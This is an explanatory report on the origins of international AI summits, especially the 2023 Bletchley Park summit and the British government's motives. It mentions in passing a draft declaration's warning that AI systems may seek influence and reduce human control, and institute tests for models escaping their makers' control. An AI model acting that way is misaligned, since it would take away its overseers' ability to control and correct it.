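# Why governments hold international AI summits, and whether enthusiasm for AI explains them

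## What the AI summits are and how their origin can be explained

Since November 2023, governments have met about once a year for a summit on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Switzerland will host a summit in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host one in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

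| Date | Host | Official name | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
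| 18–19 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | None yet |

The dates of the first three meetings come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, and those for Geneva come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Sources differ by a day or so on the New Delhi dates. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives 18–19 February, while News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the event closed on 20 February.

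Governments send representatives of very different ranks. Those at Bletchley included the prime ministers of Britain and Italy, the vice-president of the United States and a Chinese vice-minister for science. The heads of the large AI companies also attend the summits, along with researchers, international organisations and campaign groups. The summits have grown. Seoul involved about 30 governments, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. When the New Delhi summit closed, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its text, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

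The summits are not based on a treaty and have not produced one. Their declarations are not legally binding; CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative* describes the New Delhi text as a set of voluntary principles. Switzerland, the next host, does not seem eager to change this. Linda de Ventura, a Swiss member of parliament, and 14 co-signatories filed a motion asking the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding agreement about severe AI risks. The government partly shared their concern but rejected the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

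The summits have no permanent secretariat either. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) described the choice of host as "ad hoc" and the series as improvised, with the host country largely shaping the agenda to suit itself. ITU saw the series becoming more structured by mid-2025. A year later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The later reading is probably safer, although hosting has become more regular in that countries now announce themselves as hosts some years ahead.

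As a result, the agenda changes with the host. Bletchley dealt mainly with safety, Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris ran five tracks that included the future of work and culture. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues thought that hosts' freedom to fit the meeting to their national interests and industry had helped to bring in senior politicians. They also acknowledged that a few determined leaders in Britain and France might deserve the credit. It is similarly hard to tell whether the summits exist because of a general cause or because of the wishes of the particular people who shaped them.

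### What governments were already doing

International talks on AI began before Bletchley. Since 2017 the ITU has run an annual summit called AI for Good, which showcases uses of the technology in areas such as healthcare, disaster response and education. It is closer to a technology fair attended by diplomats than to a summit. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the Geneva summit, praised AI for Good as a place to demonstrate practical applications rather than merely debate them.

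The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, went further in May 2019. Its council, meeting at the level of ministers, adopted what the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The text sets out principles meant to encourage innovation while protecting human rights and democratic values. The OECD (2019) announced that all 36 member countries had signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. A month later the leaders of the G20 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. So presidents and prime ministers had endorsed a text on AI four years before Bletchley, though AI was only one of many items at their meeting.

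France and Canada started the Global Partnership on AI in 2018 to support responsible development of the technology. It is a standing body of governments and outside experts, which the OECD now hosts, and it has never drawn as much public attention as a leaders' meeting.

The closest forerunner was a summit on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, less than nine months before Bletchley. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it, with South Korea as co-host. Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023) lists 2,000 attendees from 100 countries, including foreign ministers. The summit issued a joint "call to action", which, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), asked for military AI to be placed higher on the political agenda. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the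 Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 states behind it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, put the number above 60 and noted that academics and human rights experts had complained that the text had no legal force.

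Several claims of novelty for Bletchley therefore need trimming. It was not the first large international meeting on AI, and it did not produce the first text that both Washington and Beijing could accept. Its novelty lay in a combination: a head of government invited other leaders to a meeting whose entire business was AI in general, with the stress on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. None of the older forums had made those systems its special subject, and this is the gap that Velasco, Martinet and colleagues say the series filled. (The field has since become more crowded; the UN, for one, has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.)

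Governments were writing principles for AI in 2019, well before most voters had used a chatbot, so the excitement of 2023 cannot explain why governments first paid attention to AI. At most, it explains why the subject moved from ministers and specialists to prime ministers.

### Three questions inside one

Explaining why governments hold AI summits means answering at least three questions. The first is why governments pay attention to AI at all. The second is why they chose to hold a summit when they could have passed domestic laws, funded a research body, left the matter to the G7 or opened treaty talks. The third is why a particular summit happened when and where it did.

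Switzerland shows that the reasons for paying attention to AI can differ widely from the reasons for a summit's form. When the government announced its interest in hosting, it described the summits as places to discuss both the opportunities and the risks that AI presents to society, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). For the Geneva meeting, Switzerland would rather receive ministers responsible for AI than heads of state and government. Rösti presented this as a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* gives the plainer reason that a leaders' meeting would cost too much for the budget of about six million francs.

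The Swiss president called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", and the summit there will run back-to-back with AI for Good. But Rösti also told a Swiss digital industry forum that the government's main aim was to promote the country to AI companies, and that progress in international cooperation came second. Taken alone, the choice of Geneva would suggest that AI summits are trade promotion, while the theme would suggest that they exist to balance innovation against risk. There is evidence for both conclusions, but they answer different questions.

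The question about form has received less study than the other two. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three purposes of the summits. Countries can use them to share evidence and reach a common understanding, to have a venue and a "hook" for announcements, and to harmonise their domestic rules and make agreements with companies. Its example of the second purpose is the US executive order on AI, which the Biden administration issued just before Bletchley. Such a hook is equally useful to governments that fear AI and governments that want to sell it, so the choice of a summit reveals rather little by itself about why a government cares about AI.

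### How a subject gets onto the agenda

Political scientists have a body of work on why officials take up some subjects and neglect others. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) remains the usual starting point. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health and transport, and he came to doubt that policy runs in an orderly way from problem to solution. In his account three streams flow more or less independently:

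- **Problems.** A condition becomes a problem once figures, crises or complaints persuade officials that they ought to do something about it.
- **Policies.** Specialists float proposals, combine them and drop them, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest.
- **Politics.** Elections, changes of government, the public mood and organised lobbying decide what a leader wants to be seen doing.

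A subject rises on the political agenda when the three come together in what Kingdon called a "policy window", a short period when action is possible. A shift in problems or in politics opens the window. "Policy entrepreneurs", people ready to put their time and reputation into a proposal they favour, then try to get it through before the window closes. The proposal may well be older than the problem they attach it to.

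Applied to AI, Kingdon's account is a reason not to look for a single cause. Expert alarm might supply the problem, an existing plan for testing models the policy, and a prime minister seeking an international role the politics. If any one of these had been missing, there might have been no summit. But the account is too easy to fit after the event, because any summit that took place will have had some problem, proposal and politician behind it. Testing it properly requires cases in which leaders did not meet. Kingdon also wrote about one national government, whereas a summit needs dozens of governments to accept an invitation.

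A "focusing event" is one of the things that can open a window. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines the term narrowly. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Kingdon had used the term more loosely, to cover a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience as well as a disaster.

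The difference matters for AI because no disaster preceded the Bletchley summit. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot quickly drew enormous attention, which is enough for the loose sense of the term. The release fits Birkland's definition only if one treats a capable chatbot as a hint of worse to come, and people were arguing about exactly that.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

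The name "AI Safety Summit" suggests that governments meet because they are worried about the risks of AI. On this explanation, they came to believe that AI could do serious damage, saw that no country could prevent it alone, and met to limit the danger. If this is right, we would expect the host to invite whoever builds the most powerful systems, including rivals, because an agreement among friends would leave much of the danger in place. We would also expect governments to accept some disadvantages, such as rules that their own companies dislike.

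Governments may instead have attended the summits for economic and technical benefits. Countries with strong AI industries want customers and investment. Countries without them want computing power, skills and access to good models, which diplomats call capacity-building. Talk of safety can also serve these aims, because people are quicker to buy what they trust. A declaration full of safety language therefore doesn't refute this explanation, though a decision to hold back something profitable would.

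Leaders may also have met because AI had attracted so much money, so many users and so many predictions that no politician could ignore it. This explanation is hard to separate from the other motives, because a boom can raise both hopes of gain and fears of harm. Enthusiasm is a separate explanation only if a big enough boom brings leaders together whatever people hope or fear from the technology. That claim can be tested against other technologies that have had booms.

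Finally, the host may have had its own reasons for holding a summit. Unlike in benefit-seeking, the reward would come from the meeting rather than the technology, so a summit on another fashionable subject might have served as well. We would then expect the date to suit a leader's political calendar and the agenda to change whenever a new country takes over. This explains much about when and where a summit is held, but little about why the guests came.

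The predictions compare as follows.

| What to look at | Risk concern | Benefit-seeking | Scale of enthusiasm | Host's own interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the decision | Soon after credible warnings or an accident | When rivals pull ahead or large investments are up for grabs | Near a peak in investment, use and press coverage | When the host's leader needs a success |
| Invitation list | Those able to cause or prevent the harm, rivals included | Investors, companies, countries seeking access | Broad, following fame and market size | Guests who add to the host's standing |
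| Stated purpose | Named dangers and ways to reduce them | Growth, adoption, wider access | Transformation in general, with no definite problem | The host's leadership and suitability |
| Text agreed | Testing, risk thresholds, shared evidence | Investment, skills, capacity-building | Phrases that would suit any new technology | Whatever most guests will sign |
| Money announced | Public funds for safety research and testing | Data centres, company investment, development funds | Sums that rise and fall with the market | Projects in the host country, timed for the meeting |
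| Other technologies | Leaders meet over feared technologies, even unprofitable ones | Leaders meet over profitable ones, feared or not | Leaders meet over every comparable boom | Leaders meet wherever a willing host appears |

Stated purpose is the weakest of these tests, because supporters of any of the four explanations can find a suitable sentence in what the British government said about the first summit. Its announcement, UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions a warning by dozens of experts that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It also credits the AI sector with contributing £3.7 billion to the British economy and 50,000 jobs, argues that leaving the European Union lets Britain act faster, and reports that the American software company Palantir will make the country its European base for AI development.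 Three months later, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that nations should "harness its potential and contain its risks", according to UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*.

Timing does not separate the explanations well either, because the warnings and the commercial rush came within the same few months. Whom governments invite and what they fund are better evidence. A government has to give something up to include a rival or pay for a testing body, so it is less likely to do either for show. But a rival's presence also makes the host look important, so the guest list can support two explanations at once.

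Comparing AI with other technologies offers the best chance of telling the explanations apart, because fear and commercial excitement did not always rise together in those cases. If a technology attracted vast investment but no leaders' meeting, that would be strong evidence that great enthusiasm alone is not enough to cause a summit. But there are few cases to compare, and they differ from AI in many ways besides the one being tested. The four explanations may also apply to different summits, since Britain's reasons for hosting one in 2023 need not have been India's in 2026.

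## Bletchley Park 2023: the first summit

At the start of 2023, little in British policy suggested that the country would host a summit on AI safety. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of AI regulation in the UK, the government's strategy had begun with adapting rules already in place. By 2022 ministers called their approach "pro-innovation". They asked existing regulators to use a light touch and focus on how people used AI, such as for deciding on bank loans, and they avoided regulating the technology itself.

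*From Turing to Tomorrow* dates concern among some people in Britain about catastrophic AI risks to around 2012, when companies such as London-based DeepMind began to produce impressive results, although regulators were then mostly discussing bias and discrimination. In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018), a House of Lords committee recommended that the government convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to work out a common ethical framework for AI, but no such summit took place. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal and the specialists were available years before a prime minister had a use for them.

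### From white paper to summit in ten weeks

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. According to Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, its popularity revived a once niche belief that AI could threaten humanity's existence and prompted policymakers to consider regulation.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily. According to Perrigo, many in the industry dismissed the pause as unenforceable.

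The British government did not take up the idea. On 29 March it published a white paper, *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach*. Ministers later summarised it in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) as containing five principles for regulators and a commitment to monitor risks. In April the government added £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose original job was to help Britain safely adopt foundation models, large general-purpose systems of the kind behind ChatGPT.

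At their summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, asked their ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process", a working group on generative AI. They suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and disinformation, which have little to do with human extinction. In the same month, the British technology secretary, Chloe Smith, invited AI executives to Downing Street and asked them how the UK could lead in tackling AI risks, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*.

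On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the three leading AI laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", but does not mention a summit. Sunak told them that AI safety would increasingly be an international effort, "as agreed at the G7", which was a generous reading of what the G7 leaders had agreed. He also said that the UK was well placed to lead the discussion.

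TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a livelier account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. After a polite conversation about opportunities for the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit and persuaded each of them to let British officials test their company's latest models before release.

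The dates don't match, because the declaration appears to be the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Its signatories, including all three executives, wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Perhaps the executives had already signed it and Sunak knew, or perhaps the people who spoke to TIME had merged two conversations. If Sunak did issue invitations on 24 May, the public statement cannot have given him the idea of a summit, though it did give him a justification. The joint statement is safer evidence, because it dates from the day of the meeting and shows that extinction was already under discussion in Downing Street.

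The statement of 30 May increased alarm about AI. When Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

In the ten weeks between the white paper and the announcement, ministers who had been concerned with uses of AI inside Britain became interested in the most powerful models themselves, wherever companies built them. They also wanted the state to test those models, which until then only the companies had done. The government was no keener on new laws, and the summit added to its light-touch policy without replacing it. In October, Sunak was still telling audiences that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", as the New Statesman reported.

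No accident forced this change, so the most likely cause is that the people building AI told the prime minister it might be dangerous, at a time when ChatGPT had made their claims easier to believe. Sunak gave the same reason a few days later, but it doesn't explain why he found the warnings so useful.

### The announcement of 7 June

The table matches the main passages of the government's press release with the four explanations.

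| Passage in the release | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|
| Countries, companies and researchers are to agree measures "to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks" | Risk concern |
| Experts have compared AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons | Risk concern |
| The AI sector contributes billions to the economy; OpenAI and Anthropic have opened London offices; Palantir will base its European AI work in Britain | Benefit-seeking |
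| The government will spend £900 million on computing power | Benefit-seeking |
| AI is "extraordinarily fast moving" and belongs with the "paradigm-shifting" inventions of history | Scale of enthusiasm |
| Britain ranks third in AI, can act quickly outside the EU and is "well-placed to convene" | Host's own interests |

Only the passages about risk describe what delegates would do at the summit, which was to consider the dangers of AI, "including frontier systems", and how countries could reduce them together. In the commercial passages, the UK Government argued that Britain was a suitable host. On this reading, concern about risk explains the subject of the meeting, and ambition explains why Britain wanted to hold it.

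But the release was also advertising. It contains supportive quotations from executives at DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty, a British AI company, but none from a university or a campaign group. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, did not mention safety in his. He wrote that the ability to make use of AI would determine which organisations "succeed and ultimately survive". However, Palantir's announcement is weak evidence that the summit was a way of attracting investment, because the government gave no sum for it, attributed the company's decision to British expertise in AI and did not suggest that the summit had played a part.

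This mixture arose partly because the release covered Sunak's whole visit to Washington to meet President Biden, including extra scholarships for study in Britain and the United States. A government press office would probably have included trade news whatever the summit was for.

Five days later Sunak himself connected safety with growth. In a speech to the technology industry, *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) named economic growth as one of his five priorities and promised to make Britain the best place in the world to start and grow a technology business. He said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers, "and that's why leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He compared the coming summit with the UN climate conferences and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He closed by describing all of this as part of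 his goal to make the country the best in the world for tech.

Taken literally, the speech treats safety as part of industrial policy. But a politician speaking to investors would say the same thing even if the warnings had alarmed him.

The taskforce's money is better evidence than the speeches. On 24 May the government said the taskforce would improve public services, then added that it would also work on safety. On 7 June its purpose was to "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI". By 12 June Sunak was describing the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other government had provided. At that point only the description had changed. Over the summer the programme itself changed, from largely a way of spreading AI through the British state to mainly a way of testing it. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had argued in the Financial Times that April for slowing the race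 to "God-like AI", became chair. In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, and it recruited safety researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, according to UK Parliament.

### How insiders and observers explained it

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who served as the prime minister's representative for the summit, gave the fullest statement of the official case in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, days before the event. He saw ChatGPT as one point on an exponential curve rather than a watershed. GPT-4 had taken 100 million times more computing power than an image-recognition model of a decade earlier, and the next generation might involve another hundredfold increase in investment. He argued that nobody, including the companies, knew what those models would be able to do. If they made it easier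 to design biological or cyber weapons, governments would need to know, and they could not leave companies to "mark their own homework", but until then they had lacked the skills and equipment to find out for themselves.

Clifford's job was to promote the summit, so his account is not neutral. It does fit what the organisers did, though. The five objectives that the government published in September were:

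- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI;
- a process for international collaboration;
- safety measures for individual organisations;
- joint research, including ways of evaluating models;
- a showcase of the good that safe AI could do.

Four of the five objectives deal with risk, and the last is the showcase. Clifford also made a commercial argument, writing that British leadership on safety was "already attracting cutting-edge talent and investment".

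Outside the government, more people suspected political motives. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, discussed Sunak's motives a week before the summit in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023). He suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have concluded that AI was his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from trouble at home. This would explain the hurry to hold an international summit before Britain had settled its own regulatory position. The government had put off its response to comments on the white paper until after the meeting. Yet Gill thought Sunak should also be "taken at his word", since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes.

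Sunak may have hurried for another reason. He and Clifford both expected a new generation of models in 2024, and Sunak wanted the government to be able to test them before release. Fear of those models or of the next election could explain why he wanted a summit in the autumn of 2023, so the timing isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

Gill (2023), writing after the event in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, was somewhat more sardonic. The effort that went into the two days suggested to him a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy" and perhaps another on his future, because some commentators had predicted that Sunak would take a job in Silicon Valley. Gill's main evidence was Sunak's conversation with Musk on the evening after the summit, in which Sunak interviewed Musk for Musk's own social media platform and did not challenge his wilder predictions. Gill also saw the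 appeal of showing that Britain after Brexit could offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules, but he doubted that the alternative would have much influence coming from a country outside the larger trading bloc.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and came away more impressed. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that it was obviously in Britain's interest to lead, and that few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have bet on other countries allowing it to. He pointed out that Britain had not competed for the summit as cities compete for the Olympic Games. In his view, there would have been no meeting without the British initiative, and the world would have repeated the neglect of security that marked the early internet. If Martin is right that nobody else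 was preparing a summit, the wishes of one government, and perhaps of one man, explain much of why the first one happened when it did.

Martin also reported that delegates disagreed about what they were there to prevent. Some feared human extinction. Others, prominently Meta's executives, were optimists who thought the dangers modest. Martin put himself with the "securo-pragmatists", who saw a set of separate and manageable problems, from disinformation to bioweapons. "Risk concern" therefore united the delegates less than the summit's name implies.

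British ministers presented dealing with AI's dangers as a way to secure its benefits. A government discussion paper, quoted by Gill and published the week before the summit, called the loss of public trust in AI "the overarching risk" because it could permanently deny people the benefits. The science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, went further at a reception in DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the meeting. She told guests that, for her, "the biggest risk" was "missing out" on the opportunities, as Perrigo reported. Hospitals and transport networks would not adopt the technology, she argued, if people were terrified or if government failed to deal with the dangers.

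This is an attempt to gain AI's benefits, presented in the language of safety, and it is probably the strongest evidence in the British case that economic hopes were more than press-release advertising. It does not fully explain Sunak's own position. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given in October, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" and admitted that a speech about opportunities would have been easier. He then repeated, almost word for word, the claim that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). Officials worried mainly about public trust would have been unlikely to publicize the risk of human extinction.

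### Companies, funders and the charge of capture

Some critics thought that the alarm had come from people with an interest in raising it. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that the summit reflected it. Her worry was that rules written on the industry's terms would entrench the companies already in the lead. Small competitors find it harder to pay for licences and tests, so a large company can gain from regulation that it appears to be accepting as a sacrifice. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw a government trying to get close to the powerful American AI industry and borrowing the glow of wartime codebreaking to do it. (A few critics regard the warnings themselves as a form of hype.)

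The companies plainly had access to the government. Their chief executives met Sunak two weeks before he announced the summit, two of them praised it in the press release, and all three companies had promised his government early access to their models. But the government also made a demand the companies opposed, which is evidence against complete capture. According to TIME, British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft and feared that other governments would soon make the same demand. Officials dropped the request once it became clear that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked.

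The government began with a request that the companies considered out of the question, which it would not have done if it had only wanted to please them. But it retreated easily, which shows how little it could demand. British officials concluded that friendly relations with the laboratories mattered more than a confrontation that might end their access. The industry seems to have had more influence over the terms of the government's safety work than over whether that work should exist. The companies also did not all take the same position. Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download, arrived as a leading optimist and found delegates sceptical of that practice, as Michael Frank noted in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

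Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, claimed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the movement, had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, according to Fortune (2025). As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The article also included a reply that the funding supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks and realising the benefits.

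Sacks was talking about American opinion two years after Bletchley, and his poll doesn't show what caused the difference between the two countries. His claim does have some basis in Britain. People close to the movement had been studying AI risk at Oxford and Cambridge for a decade, and they were among the experts available when ministers sought advice. But the taskforce's advisory board was not made up of activists. One of its seven members, Paul Christiano, came from a research group devoted to keeping AI under human control. Three held senior posts in intelligence or national security, including the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The others were Bengio, Clifford and a former chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

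Philanthropic money probably helped keep the worried researchers employed until politicians became interested. It is much harder to see how that money could have produced the chief executives' warnings or the security agencies' interest.

### China and the guest list

In its June announcement, the UK Government spoke of working with "likeminded allies". By October it had also invited China. In a speech before the summit, Sunak said that a serious strategy for AI safety had to include all the leading AI powers, according to Silicon UK's *PM Rishi Sunak Outlines AI Risks, Cautions Against Rush To Regulation*. Martin, in the Blavatnik School of Government's account, called the invitation a "very big call" and presumed that Britain had secured American consent. He added that leaving China out would have done nothing to slow its development of AI.

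Inviting China drew criticism and also limited what the summit could discuss. Delegates discussed cyberattacks as a threat from criminals and other non-state groups. In Washington, as Frank observed in CSIS's account, much of the debate about AI and cybersecurity was about China itself, from industrial espionage to disinformation. Britain could hardly raise that with a Chinese vice-minister in the room. The organisers accepted a less complete discussion of risk so that the second-largest AI power would take part, as we would expect from a host concerned about risk. A host interested only in trade or good publicity among allies would have had an easier time without China. However, a text signed by both the United States and China was also a considerable political success for a British prime minister, and Sunak made the most of it in his closing speech.

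Other parts of the guest list fit the risk explanation less well. Nine of the countries present belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Several of them could not have built a frontier model. British officials wanted countries from every region and income group, partly because some of the older forums consisted of advanced economies. That is one reason Britain chose a summit over an existing forum such as the G7, which did not include China. Britain was also helping to negotiate the first treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, as Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes, but that treaty dealt with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

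The meeting was nevertheless small. Organisers expected about 100 people and struggled to attract leaders. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, confirmed her attendance only a week beforehand. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit were not on the guest list, so they met separately at the British Library. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why the civil society representatives were mostly British and American if the conversation was truly global.

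Critics linked the narrow guest list to a narrow idea of risk. They argued that people already harmed by biased or faulty systems had less of a hearing than people worried about machines that did not yet exist. Harris took up the complaint in a speech at the American embassy on the first day, asking whether an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm would not find that "existential for him". Her speech showed that the most important guest did not share all of the host's priorities. The organisers seem to have listened to some extent. Kak told Perrigo that the scope had widened late in the preparations to include nearer-term harms, which she welcomed.

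### What the summit produced

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They accepted that AI poses short-term and longer-term risks, said that developers of powerful systems are responsible for making those systems safe, and promised to work together to identify and reduce the risks.

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes a draft of the declaration dated 16 October. In it, British officials wrote of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the models' "most dangerous capabilities" and warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Negotiators kept the word "catastrophic" but changed "most dangerous capabilities" to "most significant capabilities", and they replaced the warning about AI seeking influence with a drier phrase about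 unintended issues of control. The final text also opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. Although negotiators softened the British language, governments as different as China's, India's and Saudi Arabia's still endorsed a text that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophe.

On the second day, a smaller group of "like-minded" governments, which did not include China, agreed with the companies to collaborate on testing new models before release. Sunak presented the agreement as a landmark, but Perrigo noted that he did not explain how it differed from the early access that three of the companies had already promised in June.

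The most solid result was the first AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the permanent AI Safety Institute, and Harris announced an American institute in the same week. Some journalists thought that Harris's announcement, together with Biden's executive order two days earlier, had upstaged the British. Martin preferred to think that Britain's summit had given the United States a deadline and pushed it to act, though he offered no evidence that it would otherwise have waited.

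The British institute had £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release. Its staff tested whether models could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and looked for signs that a model might escape its makers' control. They could find dangers but not certify that a model was safe. They often did not publish their results or reveal whether a company had acted on them, and they depended on the companies' goodwill for access. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

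The summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. In October, British officials had circulated a proposal for an annual "state of the science" review, in which academics nominated by the participating countries would only summarise existing research. Two days before the meeting, Sunak (2023) proposed in a newspaper article that a "truly global expert panel" write it, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body whose assessments give governments a common scientific starting point. Every country at Bletchley agreed to nominate experts, Bengio agreed to chair the first report, and Britain supplied the secretariat. Bengio was hardly a neutral choice, since he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, but governments with other views could take part through the experts they nominated.

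Opinions of the summit as a whole varied less than the criticism beforehand would suggest. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, called it a "major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). Gill thought the package was limited in focus but close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. Martin thought the agreements had little detail and called the event "more a conference than a summit".

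### Why Britain did it

The British government could sell British technology at other events. Sunak opened London Tech Week in June, and the government held a Global Investment Summit at Hampton Court on 27 November, less than four weeks after the AI meeting. Bletchley had a Chinese delegation, a scientific panel and a public warning about extinction, none of which an event for investors would have required. Some politicians thought the emphasis on safety was bad for business. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports that a Lords committee concluded early in 2024 that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and that Britain could miss an "AI goldrush".

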